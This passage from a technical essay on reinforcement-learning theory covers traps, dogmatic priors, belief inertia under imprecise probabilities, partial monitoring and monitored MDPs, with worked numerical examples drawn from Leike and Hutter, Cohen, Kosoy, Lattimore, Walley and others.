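Deciding whether any sequence works for all 200 is the satisfiability problem, a standard NP-hard problem. If such a sequence exists, the best plan is worth 1. Otherwise, it is worth at most 199/200. So an efficient algorithm that always came within less than 1/200 of the best value would also solve the satisfiability problem.

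The trap disappears if the agent returns to the start whenever it reaches the end. It can then turn left everywhere on its first trip and, if that fails, right everywhere on its second. One of the two trips must include a turn listed in the true hypothesis. The agent loses some time but doesn't have to solve any puzzle, because it no longer needs a single plan that works under every hypothesis.

An infra-Bayesian agent faces the full difficulty too, because each of the 200 environments is also a law. The problem is manageable if the list is very short. With ten deterministic hypotheses, a computer can plan for each of the 1,023 possible sets of surviving hypotheses. One open question in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* is how well an efficient algorithm can do on longer lists.

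### What happens to agents that keep exploring

Posterior sampling fails around traps because it sometimes acts on an unlikely hypothesis. Suppose the agent gets the one-door offer every round and gives a weight of 0.05 to the door being good. With s = 0.4, it should never open the door. But each round it has a 5% chance of sampling the hypothesis that the door is good and acting on it. Declining doesn't change its beliefs, so this chance stays the same, and the probability that it declines 100 offers in a row is about 0.6%.

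Leaving traps out of the hypotheses doesn't make the agent safer. Matolcsi's bandit learner never stops exploring. If it tries an unpromising arm with probability 1/t in round t, starting in round 2, the chance that it has never pulled that arm by round N is 1/N, or 0.1% after 1,000 rounds. If pulling that arm is deadly, the agent has almost certainly died by then because of the exploration its guarantee depends on.

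Regret may be too strict a standard, since it permanently counts early mistakes against an agent. A weaker standard would require only that the agent eventually do as well as it can from its current situation. Every policy meets this standard in the two-door problem, because no policy can do any better once a door is open. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) showed that even this weaker standard is too demanding in a dangerous world.

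They use a definition from earlier work by Lattimore and Hutter. A policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment ν with computable probabilities,

$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t\to\infty$$

with probability 1. Here h_{<t} is the agent's history before round t, V^π is the expected discounted average reward from that point on, and V\* is the highest value any policy could achieve from there. The discount schedule stays fixed while time passes, unlike in the definition of learnability.

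The proof also assumes that, in the true environment, the agent's value never approaches 1, the value of getting the maximum reward forever. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption "No Heaven". The agent may still get the maximum reward in infinitely many rounds.

Suppose the agent has endless opportunities to press a red button, but presses it five times and then never again. Consider another environment that behaves identically until the sixth press, then gives the maximum reward forever. This environment is also computable, and the agent's history in it would be the same, so the agent would never press the button a sixth time there either. Pressing it would give a value of 1, but the agent's own value would stay clearly below 1. That contradicts asymptotic optimality, so the agent must press the button infinitely often. The same argument works for any computable sequence of actions,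 started from any recognisable situation that keeps coming up.

If each attempt has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001, that is less than one in 20,000 after 10,000 attempts. By the theorem, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to the agent. When the event is the agent's destruction, Cohen and colleagues call the inaccessible case incapacitation. They argue that an agent in the real world that can't find any way to destroy itself has lost most of its abilities, much as a psychiatric hospital may have to take away even a patient's pens. They prove a similar result for agents that only come close to optimal on average over time, as long as the dangerous opportunity comes up in a fixed share of rounds.

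The theorem doesn't specify when the disaster will come, and an agent that explored very rarely might operate for a long time first. The result also depends on which possibilities the agent has to take seriously. An agent that may rule out "the sixth press leads to paradise" from the start doesn't have to press the button. But then its designer has to know which possibilities it can safely ignore, which is what exploration was supposed to reveal. One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing out on a great deal.

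A Bayes-optimal agent can make the same choice. AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment, isn't asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues think this seems reasonable given their theorem. In their small example, the discount factor is 0.9 and one action always gives a reward of 0.5. With probability 1/2, another action always gives 0. Otherwise, it gives 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on, with early rounds the most likely. Trying the uncertain action once at the start, and keeping to it if it gives 1, is worth 0.5875, so the agent should explore. But if it tries the action in round 100 and gets 0, the probability that the action will always give 0 rises to 102/103. Any plan that tries it again is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent returns to the sure 0.5 for good. If the action would have started giving 1 in round 101, the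 agent gets half the reward it could for the rest of its life and never sees anything that would reveal this.

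## How far does caution depend on hypotheses that are never tested?

AIXI, the idealised agent of the previous section, could give up on a promising action after a single bad trial. With a different prior, it may never try the action at all. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how to construct such a prior for almost any routine. The agent starts out believing that any departure from the routine will very probably reduce its reward to 0 for ever. It therefore never departs and never finds out whether the belief is true. They call this a dogmatic prior.

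### How the dogmatic prior works

The construction starts from an ordinary prior that gives some weight to every computable environment. Averaging the environments by these weights gives a mixture, ξ, which the agent uses to make predictions. Leike and Hutter then define a new environment, ν. It behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows a fixed policy π, but after the first departure from π the reward is 0 for ever. The dogmatic prior combines the two:

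$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

Here ε is a small positive number. The weights add up to less than 1, which the framework allows, and only their ratio matters. With ε = 0.1, the punishing environment has ten times the weight of the ordinary mixture, or about 91% of the total.

The theorem holds for any computable policy π, any such mixture ξ and any ε > 0. It assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the agent has finitely many actions and possible observations, and that the discount weights have a finite sum. After any history h in which the agent has followed π, if continuing to follow π is still worth more than ε under ξ, then the next action π prescribes is the only optimal action under ξ′.

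In the proof, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything the agent sees while it obeys, so its observations cannot shift weight from one to the other, and its belief in punishment stays at 1/(1 + ε). Departing is worth 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. Obeying is worth more than ε, so the agent keeps obeying. With ε = 0.1, the expected value of departing is at most 0.091, even if departing would in fact earn the maximum reward forever.

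An agent with a dogmatic prior can get stuck on any bandit arm that has a positive expected reward. For example, if the agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, a prior that is dogmatic about a policy that gets only every third bit right will keep its average reward at 1/3, which is less than it would get by guessing at random. The agent abandons the policy only when it expects almost no reward from following it.

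Leike and Hutter point out that AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the truth while it follows that policy. But it doesn't learn the value of actions it never takes. Pure prediction doesn't have this problem. Even with a poor universal prior, a predictor makes only a limited number of extra errors on a computable sequence, because it receives the next bit whatever it predicted. An agent's actions partly determine what data it receives, so a bad prior can stop it from ever collecting the data that would correct that prior.

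### Punishment as a law

The original proof adds a single environment, built from the whole mixture, that punishes departures from π. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to classes that don't contain the mixture by giving each environment a twin that behaves the same while the agent follows π and punishes departures. The same construction works for laws, since any law can have a twin that differs only after the agent departs from π.

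Suppose that following the routine is worth V. Departing is worth V + g, except under a punishment law of weight e, where it is worth 0. The agent departs if (1 − e)(V + g) is greater than V, which means

$$g > \frac{eV}{1-e}$$

With V = 0.5 and e = 0.1, the agent departs only if it would gain more than about 0.056, or 11% of its present reward. With e = 0.3, the gain has to exceed 0.21. With e = 0.5, it would have to exceed 0.5, which is impossible because rewards can't be higher than 1.

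As with the single door, a longer life doesn't lower these thresholds if the punishment is permanent, but it does if the punishment ends. When e = 0.1 and the punishment lasts 100 rounds, even a gain of 0.05 justifies departing for any agent that lives longer than about 111 rounds. This fits an exception that Leike and Hutter note to their result. A Bayes-optimal agent eventually does as well as possible, however its prior divides the weights, if it can always get from any state to any other and looks further and further ahead as time passes.

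If the agent has only one law and that law includes the punishment case, no finite threshold exists. Like the single-law agent at the door, the agent obeys for any positive V, however large g is, and has zero regret.

A Bayesian's punishing environment has to be written into the prior explicitly, but a law can have the same effect merely by leaving something open. Compare two laws:

- Whenever the agent follows the routine, it earns at least 0.5 on average.
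- As long as the agent has never left the routine, it earns at least 0.5 on average.

Neither law constrains what happens during a departure. Under the first law, the agent can try something else and come back, so the stop-loss plan from the bandit example works. Under the second law, Murphy can withhold all reward after the first departure. If designers' evidence comes only from agents that never left the routine, it directly supports only the second law. Designers who claim no more than this evidence supports may write a dogmatic law without intending to.

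A hopeful outcome can offset a feared one if the two fall under different laws, but it has no influence if a single law allows both. Suppose we add a law of weight h under which departing is worth 1, and set g = 0 so that departing makes no difference under the remaining laws. The agent then departs if h(1 − V) is greater than eV. At V = 0.5, the hopeful law and the punishment law cancel out when they have equal weight. At V = 0.8, the hopeful law needs more than four times the weight of the punishment law, because an agent that already expects a high value has more to lose.

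### Doom whatever the agent does

Untested hypotheses affect a choice only if they treat the options differently. A reader of the infra-Bayesian literature asked about an agent playing a bandit game while a meteor might come through the ceiling and kill it at any moment. The reader wanted the agent to be able to ignore the meteor and play the game.

Appel replied that it can. Suppose the agent gives a weight of 0.95 to the game running as normal and 0.05 to a law under which anything could happen, including the meteor. Under the second law, Murphy kills the agent whatever it does, so every action is worth 0. An arm with a normal reward of 0.6 is then worth 0.57 overall, and one with a normal reward of 0.4 is worth 0.38, so the agent still prefers the better arm. A "meteor of bliss" that makes everything wonderful whatever the agent does would also leave the ranking unchanged.

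The reader objected that some actions, such as tearful goodbyes, might still be worth something with a meteor on the way. Suppose saying goodbye is worth 0.02 if the meteor comes and 0.3 otherwise, while the best arm is worth 0 if it comes and 0.6 otherwise. If one law allows both cases, goodbyes have a worst case of 0.02 and the arm has a worst case of 0, so the agent always says goodbye. Appel accepted this for an agent with complete Knightian uncertainty about the meteor. With separate laws, goodbyes are worth about 0.29 and the arm is worth 0.57, so the agent chooses the arm. The meteor law then changes the agent's behaviour only where the change loses very little reward in the normal world, like calling one's parents. In this example, the agent would give up at most about 0.001 of its normal reward to say goodbye.

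If nothing the agent does matters once the meteor is coming, a single law that allows for both a meteor and no meteor gives every option a worst case of 0. The maxmin rule then gives the agent no reason to prefer an arm that yields 0.6 to one that yields 0.4.

A Bayesian can also end up with a tie, though the construction is more contrived. Leike and Hutter construct an "indifference prior" for an agent that cares about only a fixed number of rounds. In effect, the agent believes that a hidden random code scrambles its actions before they reach the world, so no action is better than any other. They consider this prior unnatural, since the code must be as long as the agent's lifetime, and the tie disappears if the lifetime is extended while the prior stays fixed. A designer can produce the infra-Bayesian tie with one short law that rules nothing out.

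### Sets of priors that never narrow

In the cases so far, the agent avoids the experiment that would test its pessimistic hypotheses. An agent with a set of priors can also fail to learn from evidence it has already received, a problem philosophers call belief inertia.

Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* discusses a coin of unknown bias. An agent that wants to assume nothing might include every possible prior about the bias in its set. The probability of heads on the first toss can then be anything between 0 and 1. After 500 heads and 500 tails, most people would say the coin is close to fair. Each prior in the set also moves towards one half, but for every number between 0 and 1, the set contains a prior resistant enough to evidence to give that number after the 1,000 tosses, so the range is as wide as before.

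The statistician Peter Walley, who developed much of the theory of such sets, proposed a way out in the 1990s called the imprecise Dirichlet model. For an event that either succeeds or fails, each prior in the model behaves as if it had already seen s trials, a fraction t of which were successes. After k successes in n real trials, it gives the next success a probability of

$$\frac{k + st}{n + s}$$

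The set contains every t between 0 and 1 but only one value of s. Before any trials, the probability of success can be anything between 0 and 1. After 6 successes in 10 trials with s = 2, it lies between 6/12 and 8/12, or 0.50 and 0.67. After 60 successes in 100 trials, it lies between 0.59 and 0.61. If success is worth 1 and a safe option is worth 0.55, an agent that applies the maxmin rule to the updated set takes the safe option after 10 trials and the risky one after 100.

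Fixing s makes this possible. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, shows that if s can be arbitrarily large, the range never narrows, even though every prior in the set would eventually converge to the true chance. Capping s solves this by excluding the priors that respond most slowly to evidence. Bradley accepts that logic does not determine the cap, and treats the choice as depending on how much risk of error the agent is willing to take in its beliefs.

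The cap doesn't fully solve the problem for an infra-Bayesian agent. If all the priors in Walley's model belong to one law, Murphy can choose t very close to 0, so no plan has a better worst case than always taking the safe option. The same was true for the plain maxmin agent that faced 1,000 rounds. To learn from the successes, the agent needs separate laws, such as "the chance of success is at least 0.6", each with its own weight.

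### What happens when observations contain errors

Walley's model also assumes that the agent observes each outcome without error. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) studies what happens when observations can be wrong. The paper uses "near-ignorance" for a set of priors like Walley's, which leaves the probability of the next outcome completely open but still constrains other probabilities. For instance, no prior in Walley's set gives a probability above one half to getting one success and one failure in the next two trials.

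In the main example, a doctor wants to know what share of a population has a disease but sees only the results of a test that is sometimes wrong. If the results have a positive probability whatever the true share is, and this probability varies continuously with the share, then anything the set of priors left completely open before the tests is still completely open afterwards. In Walley's model, the probability that the next person is ill can be anywhere between 0 and 1 before testing, and this range stays the same after any number of test results.

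For example, suppose the test is wrong 1% of the time and 6 of 10 people test positive. If almost nobody is ill, all six results must be errors, and the observed sequence has a probability of about one in a trillion. The sequence is about 1.2 billion times as likely under the best alternative explanation. But if a prior gave only a one-in-a-trillion chance that more than a negligible share of people are ill, it would still assign a probability of over 99.8% to almost nobody being ill after these results. Walley's set contains priors this extreme and more extreme. A perfect test would prevent the problem, because one positive result would show that somebody is ill, but the problem remains with any error rate above 0, even one in a billion.

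Predicting only the test results doesn't help. If the agent takes the 1% error rate into account, the probability that the next test will be positive still ranges from 0.01 to 0.99. According to Piatti and colleagues, people who use Walley's model usually ignore observation errors and get useful results. Piatti and colleagues leave open how a procedure that is hard to justify in theory can work well in practice.

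With a single moderate prior, a tiny error rate makes almost no difference. But a sufficiently wide set of priors always contains one that can attribute all the evidence to errors, even if the error rate is one in a billion. This matters for any agent that learns through sensors, because its designer might reasonably expect such rare errors to be negligible.

### Is inertia the right response to ignorance?

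Walley didn't regard inertia as a defect in the case of complete ignorance. According to Bradley, he considered the set of all possible priors a rather trivial model, and therefore suitable for a rather trivial state of uncertainty. Some of these priors assign tails a probability close to 1 after heads is observed, and somebody who can't rule them out has no view about what the evidence means.

The philosopher James Joyce likewise accepts inertia for the coin of unknown bias. Vallinder quotes him as saying "You cannot learn anything in cases of pronounced ignorance", because learning requires some prior view of how data should change one's beliefs. Joyce also mentions, without endorsing the idea, that one might avoid inertia by excluding priors that start too close to 0 or 1 and priors that rule out some range of biases entirely.

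Vallinder proves that this solution fails. Suppose the initial probability of heads has to lie between 0.1 and 0.9. A prior that starts at 0.89, weighted as if by 8,750 earlier tosses, still gives heads a probability of 0.85 after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses. More generally, after any finite set of results, every value in the initial range is still the probability of heads under some permitted prior, so the range can widen but never narrow.

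Vallinder also argues that the problem extends far beyond unknown coins. Joyce uses sets because he thinks beliefs shouldn't go further than the evidence. Without any evidence, this seems to require a set that leaves every factual claim completely open. The agent can then narrow its beliefs about a claim only if it learns that the claim is true or false, or learns its objective chance. To learn a chance from the symmetry of a coin, it would need some confidence in physics, which it also lacks. Vallinder concludes that almost every belief would be inert, and that an agent has to start with commitments that its evidence doesn't justify.

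Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, adds that inertia can make an agent's beliefs depend on whether it received evidence before or after becoming aware of new possibilities.

Walley and Joyce are right about an agent that has no idea how the past bears on the future, but few agents that anyone would build or trust are in that state. Vallinder thinks one promising option is to give each prior in the set a weight that changes with the evidence. Infra-Bayesianism does something similar, but it weights whole laws rather than individual priors. Whether its agent avoids inertia therefore depends again on how much its designer puts inside each law.

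### Can a better list of hypotheses remove the problem?

One natural defence against punishment laws is a prior that favours simple hypotheses. If a punishment law takes 10 more bits to describe than the ordinary law, this prior gives it about a thousandth as much weight. With V = 0.5, the agent then departs for any gain above about 0.0005.

But the length of a description depends on the language. A dogmatic prior is a simplicity prior for a language in which the punishing environment has a short description. Leike and Hutter consider requiring short translations between the language and a standard one, in both directions. For the language they construct, one translation gets longer as the routine gets more complex, and the other needs only 4 bits when ε = 0.1. The requirement would therefore exclude dogmas about complicated routines, but perhaps not a dogma as simple as "do nothing". It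 also doesn't settle which language should be the standard. For laws, favouring simplicity may even make the problem worse, since a law that leaves the consequences of departing from the routine unspecified can be shorter than one that describes them.

Another defence is to exclude laws that the agent can't test. This works fairly well against belief inertia. Piatti and colleagues report preliminary experiments in which learning became possible once they removed priors too close to certainty, though they had no principled way to choose the cutoff. Exclusion works less well against punishment laws, which the agent can test only by risking everything. Excluding such laws would remove the absurd hypothesis that leaving the house is fatal, but also the sensible hypothesis that eating a certain mushroom is fatal.

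Designers can also force the agent to explore, but this brings back the dangers described in the previous section. Leike and Hutter's example is BayesExp, an agent that comes close to optimal on average over time whatever its prior, but has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

Defenders of infra-Bayesianism can reply that an ordinary Bayesian depends on its prior just as much. This is correct for separate laws, because the dogmatic prior was designed for a Bayesian agent and the threshold eV/(1 − e) is the same whether the hypotheses are laws or ordinary environments. A critic who objects to the infra-Bayesian agent's caution in this case must make the same objection to AIXI.

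The reply doesn't cover uncertainty inside a law. A Bayesian with e = 0.1 and V = 0.5 will depart for a gain of 0.06, while an agent whose only law allows the punishment won't depart for any gain. Vallinder makes a similar comparison for beliefs. A Bayesian may choose a stubborn prior about a coin, but an agent that must include every prior compatible with its evidence can't leave the stubborn ones out. Each prior in Vallinder's proof eventually approaches the truth, even if it takes millions of tosses, but the range given by the whole set never shrinks.

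## What if the agent never sees what its actions caused?

An agent that never sees its rewards learns nothing about which action is best, however often it tries each one. Kosoy's 2019 essay *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives the example of Alice in Dominica, who donates money to protect somebody in Africa from malaria and will probably never see whether it worked. Without observed rewards, she can't keep an average for each action, as the bandit learners in the earlier sections did.

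Partial monitoring is the theory of repeated choice in this situation. In each round, the agent picks an action, which together with a hidden outcome determines a reward and a signal. The agent knows the rules that determine both, but it sees only the signal. Its regret over T rounds is the total reward of the best single action in hindsight minus its own total reward. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Finite Stochastic Partial Monitoring* (2012) mentions two familiar special cases. In a bandit game, the signal is the reward of the chosen action. In a full-information game, the agent can work out from the signal what every action would have earned.

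### Four classes of games

In 2014, Bartók, Foster, Pál, Rakhlin and Szepesvári published a classification of games with finitely many actions and outcomes. The lowest regret that an agent can guarantee is 0 in trivial games, and grows as √T in easy games, T^(2/3) in hard games and T in hopeless games (Lattimore, 2022, *Minimax Regret for Partial Monitoring*). The classification left out some degenerate games, which Lattimore and Szepesvári covered in *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018).

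A guessing game can illustrate all four. Each round has a hidden coin, and the agent earns 1 if it names the side that is up and 0 otherwise. The rules differ slightly between rows of the table.

| Rules | Class | Growth of regret | Rough size for T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming heads earns 1 whichever side is up | Trivial | 0 | 0 |
| The agent sees whether each guess was right | Easy | √T | 1,000 |
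| The agent sees nothing after a guess, but can give up a guess to look at the coin | Hard | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| The agent never sees anything | Hopeless | T | 500,000 |

In a trivial game, one action is best under every outcome, so there is nothing to learn. In the other classes, the agent has to find out which of two actions gives a higher reward, and the class depends on where it can get that information.

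A game is easy if the agent can compare any two closely competing actions using signals from those actions, or from others that are just as good when the two are tied. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) calls this local observability. The agent needs many trials to tell apart two actions with nearly equal rewards, but it loses little reward in each trial.

A game is hard if the agent must take a clearly worse action to get the signals it needs to compare some of its other actions, like giving up a guess to look at the coin. Suppose the coin has a fixed bias and the agent looks m times. It loses about m in reward and estimates the bias with an error of about 1/√m. It may then lose about 1/√m in each of the T rounds. The total loss, roughly m + T/√m, is lowest when m is around T^(2/3). With a million rounds, the agent should look about 10,000 times.

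A game is hopeless if either of two actions could be the only best one and the agent cannot tell which gives more reward from any combination of signals, whichever actions it takes.

### A game with no traps that no agent can learn

The last row of the table is a standard example, which Lattimore calls "matching pennies in the dark". Suppose an agent plays T rounds and names heads in n of them on average. It gets the same signal every time, so n can't depend on the coin. If the coin always shows heads, the best action earns T and the agent earns n, so its regret is T − n. If the coin always shows tails, its regret is n. The two regrets add to T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more, which is at least 500 over 1,000 rounds.

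The arithmetic is the same as for the two doors, but nothing here is irreversible. The agent at the doors learned the answer one round too late to use it, while this agent faces the same choice every round but never gets a reason to switch actions. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* has an equivalent example in which an agent moves between states, knows exactly how its actions change the state and can undo any step, but still can't learn. Ruling out traps is therefore not enough to make a class of hypotheses learnable.

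### Rustichini's benchmark

In a hopeless game, every agent's regret against the best action in hindsight grows in proportion to T, but *Cleaning up the neighborhood* points out that some agents still do better than others. An agent that always guesses heads has a regret of T if the coin always shows tails, while an agent that guesses by tossing its own coin never has an expected regret above T/2.

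Rustichini had proposed a weaker benchmark in 1999, and Lattimore takes it up. Let x be the actual long-run mix of hidden outcomes. Some other mixes y would have produced the same signals with the same frequencies, whatever the agent did. We write y ~ x for these. In terms of rewards instead of Lattimore's losses, the benchmark per round is

$$V^*(x) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{y \sim x}\ r(\pi, y)$$

where π is a way of choosing among the actions, possibly at random, and r(π, y) is its expected reward under y. In other words, the agent has to match the best choice against the worst outcomes that fit the signals. Lattimore's definition also judges the agent's own choices by the worst outcomes that fit.

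When the agent never sees the outcomes, every mix of heads and tails fits the signals it receives. Naming heads with probability ½ guarantees an expected reward of 0.5, and no other choice guarantees as much, so the benchmark is 0.5. The table gives rewards and regrets per round for two infra-Bayesian agents. The first has two laws, "always heads" and "always tails", and gives "always heads" a weight of 0.6. The second has a single law that allows both.

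| Agent | Choice | Reward if always heads | Reward if always tails | Largest regret against the best action | Rustichini's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two laws | Always names heads | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| One law | Guesses at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The random guesser has no regret by Rustichini's measure, but it knows no more about the coin than before and may be earning half of what it could. The pessimism is now in the benchmark, as it is with regret under a law. If we take the outcomes that fit the signals as the credal set of a law, Rustichini's benchmark is the floor of that law. The signals determine how much Rustichini's benchmark leaves uncertain, but a designer can write a law that leaves more uncertain than the signals do.

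We can see how learning and pessimism combine by adding a light, which comes on after some of the rounds in which the coin shows heads and never after tails. If the light comes on in 60% of rounds, heads must come up at least 60% of the time. The agent should always name heads, and the benchmark is 0.6. If the light comes on in only 30% of rounds, the share of heads could be anything from 30% to 100%. The best worst case is again a random guess worth 0.5, although always naming heads might earn 0.9. (Minimax regret would name heads more often.)

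An infra-Bayesian agent can use the light too, as long as its laws connect the light to the coin. One such law is "the light comes on in at least 60% of rounds, and only after heads". Kosoy's claim that the theory assumes the worst only about the unknowable fit the door poorly, because the agent could open it. The claim fits the coin much better, because the agent has no way to find out how often the coin lands heads when the light stays off.

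No game is hopeless by Rustichini's measure, because the benchmark depends only on how often each signal occurs, and the agent can learn this by trying all the actions. Lattimore says that earlier work by Kwon and Perchet implies that this regret never has to grow faster than T^(2/3). For most games that aren't hopeless under ordinary regret, the growth rate is the same by both measures.

Some hopeless games have new rates in between. Lattimore constructed one with nine actions and eight outcomes in which Rustichini's regret grows as T^(4/7), or about 2,700 for a million rounds. The agent can find a best action by learning the sign of either of two hidden quantities. It estimates both roughly and, if neither sign is clear yet, studies the one it can learn about with smaller losses. Lattimore conjectures that there is an infinite series of such rates.

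### Goals that depend on hidden facts

Kosoy treats this as a problem about what an agent can value. AIXI and most learning theory define reward in terms of what the agent observes. But people also care about things they don't observe, such as how many people have malaria. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* considers the obvious workaround of replacing the hidden reward with its expected value given everything the agent has seen.

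This has the same flaw as replacing the two doors with a fair coin. If the agent in the dark thinks "always heads" and "always tails" are equally likely, every policy has zero regret after the replacement, even though an agent that knew the coin would earn twice as much. A guarantee about the averaged reward may therefore not hold for the real reward.

In the 2019 essay, Kosoy proposes restricting what the reward can depend on. An instrumental reward function gives the same reward to any two states that no experiment by the agent could tell apart. Kosoy proves that for every such function, some experiment is certain to end and has a result that equals, on average, the reward at the moment the experiment began. Running the experiment may reduce the agent's later rewards. In one illustration, an agent uses levers to make paperclips inside a closed box. It can open a shutter to check its progress,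 but this makes the machinery move chaotically and ruins the work.

The agent can learn with such rewards. Kosoy's algorithm alternates between posterior sampling and experiments that estimate the reward, and its regret tends to zero as the discount factor tends to 1. The proof assumes that there are no traps, the agent sees which state it is in, and the experiments take a limited time on average. For example, a robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight can see which metal each ball is made of, but has to run a test to find out which metal is heavier.

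A fact hidden from one agent may be plain to everyone else, so Kosoy is too dismissive, as a general answer, in comparing a reward that no experiment can reveal to caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster that makes no observable difference. In an example from Kosoy's own discussion of death, a bodyguard robot may have to block a bullet with its body. If the robot observes nothing after it is destroyed, it can't distinguish a future in which the person lives from one in which the person dies. An instrumental reward function must therefore give both futures the same reward, and the robot has no reason to prefer the one in which the person lives. Kosoy notes that one could allow unobservable rewards here by giving up on learnability. Kosoy also thinks it plausible that an agent with an external adviser could have such rewards after its death and still learn, but left the proof for future work.

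*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* discusses the more general case under the name "hidden rewards". The reward there depends on the states of an incomplete model of the world, which, like a law, leaves some of the dynamics unspecified. There is not yet a theory of when an agent can learn to pursue such a reward. Partial monitoring classifies the possible regret rates only where actions don't change the state of the world, and Kosoy proposes extending it to the general case. Kosoy also wants models that don't rule out any observation in advance, since the world may not fit the concepts used to define a goal. A later note in the essay links to a way of constructing such models, and Gergely Szűcs has since been working on the theory.

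### Rewards that can stay hidden forever

In *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2024), Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues developed a framework that does include states. They believe it is the first example of partial monitoring for sequences of dependent decisions. It isn't the classification that Kosoy asked for, however. At each step, the agent's action earns a reward, and a separate process called the monitor determines whether the agent sees that reward. The monitor may be a camera or a person, and the agent can sometimes influence it, though doing so may reduce the agent's reward.

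In the framework's example, a household robot spills water while its owner is out. Nobody tells it off, but the spill is just as bad as it would be with the owner at home. The framework therefore makes the reward for the robot's behaviour independent of the monitor. If the robot has seen the reward for spilling water in the kitchen, it knows that reward even when nobody is watching. But it may have no information about the rewards in a room that nobody ever monitors.

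The usual way to encourage exploration is to assume that anything unfamiliar is good until experience shows otherwise. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) shows how this can fail when rewards are hidden. An agent can collect a small coin nearby or a large one further away, and it sees what the coins are worth only after pressing a button. If it is optimistic about both, it takes the nearer one. It doesn't see the reward, so it remains just as optimistic and does the same next time. It never presses the button, because doing so looks like a waste of time.

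*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) uses pessimism instead. If the agent has never observed the reward for an action in a given state, it assumes the lowest possible value. The benchmark is the policy that would be best if every reward the agent can never observe had this value. If the agent can observe every reward at least sometimes, this is the ordinary optimal policy.

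Pessimism alone would stop the agent from looking for rewards that it could observe with some effort. The algorithm therefore sets aside some episodes only for trying to see new rewards. After n failed attempts, it estimates the chance of seeing a particular reward at no more than 1 − e^(−β/n), where the constant β sets how persistent it is. With β = 5, this limit is 39% after 10 failures and 0.5% after 1,000, so the agent gradually shifts its effort elsewhere.

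Kazemipour and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's policy is within ε of the benchmark in all but about

$$\frac{|S|\,|A|\,H}{\varepsilon^3 (1-\gamma)^5 \rho}$$

time steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, H is the maximum length of an episode, and ρ is the smallest chance of seeing any reward that the monitor ever reveals. If ρ falls from 1 to 0.05, the bound becomes 20 times as large. They show in a simpler bandit problem that this dependence on ρ is essentially unavoidable.

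The rule can be more pessimistic than Rustichini's benchmark because it treats each hidden reward separately. In the dark guessing game, it would assume a reward of 0 for naming heads and 0 for naming tails, although one of the two must be right. Every policy then has the same worst case, so the agent loses its reason to guess at random, even though doing so guarantees an expected reward of 0.5. Something similar happens if the agent can never see any reward from its environment, a case that *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) also calls hopeless. The agent then has no preference among outcomes in the environment and cares only about the penalty for monitoring.

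In the main experiment, an agent moves around a grid with a treasure chest worth 1, gold bars worth 0.1 and a snake worth −10. Some squares have a reward of −10 that the agent can never see. A button turns on a monitor that reduces the reward by 0.2 per step and reveals the other rewards, either always or only 5% of the time. Averaged over 30 runs, the new algorithm learned the benchmark policy in both versions, though more slowly at 5%. When it already knew how the 5% monitor worked, it needed about 30% fewer steps. The best earlier algorithm kept visiting the hidden squares because it started with random guesses about their rewards and never saw the rewards that would have corrected them. Across 48 test problems, the new algorithm did better in 43 and about equally well in the other five.

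These results are good evidence that the algorithm finds the rewards it can observe. They are weaker evidence for pessimism about the rest, since the hidden squares in the grid really were as bad as the agent assumed. The new algorithm would have avoided those squares even if they had contained treasure. Kazemipour and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between gold bars, a snake and a path whose result the agent can never see. The agent takes the gold even when the path leads to a more valuable treasure chest. They also note that the earlier algorithm would eventually learn the benchmark policy if it started with pessimistic guesses instead of random ones.

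## How should one choose when no amount of data will settle the question?

A quantity is partially identified if unlimited data of the available kind would only narrow it to a range. The hidden squares in the grid experiment were an extreme case, because the agent could learn nothing about their rewards. Economists have studied a milder case, in which data narrow the possibilities up to a point and then stop helping. Charles Manski began the formal study of such problems in 1989, and his standard example is a choice between two medical treatments.

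### Bounds that a larger study can't narrow

Suppose a health planner has to choose between treatments A and B for a large group of patients. A is an old treatment that succeeds in 50% of cases. B is new, and the only study of it recorded outcomes for 40% of the patients who received it. Among those patients, B succeeded 75% of the time. The outcomes for the other 60% are missing, and nobody knows why.

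If m is the success rate among the missing patients, B's overall success rate is

$$0.4 \times 0.75 + 0.6 \times m = 0.3 + 0.6m$$

Since m can be anything from 0 to 1, B's success rate lies between 0.3 and 0.9. The width of this range, 0.6, equals the share of missing outcomes. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, derives the same result for any outcome between 0 and 1.

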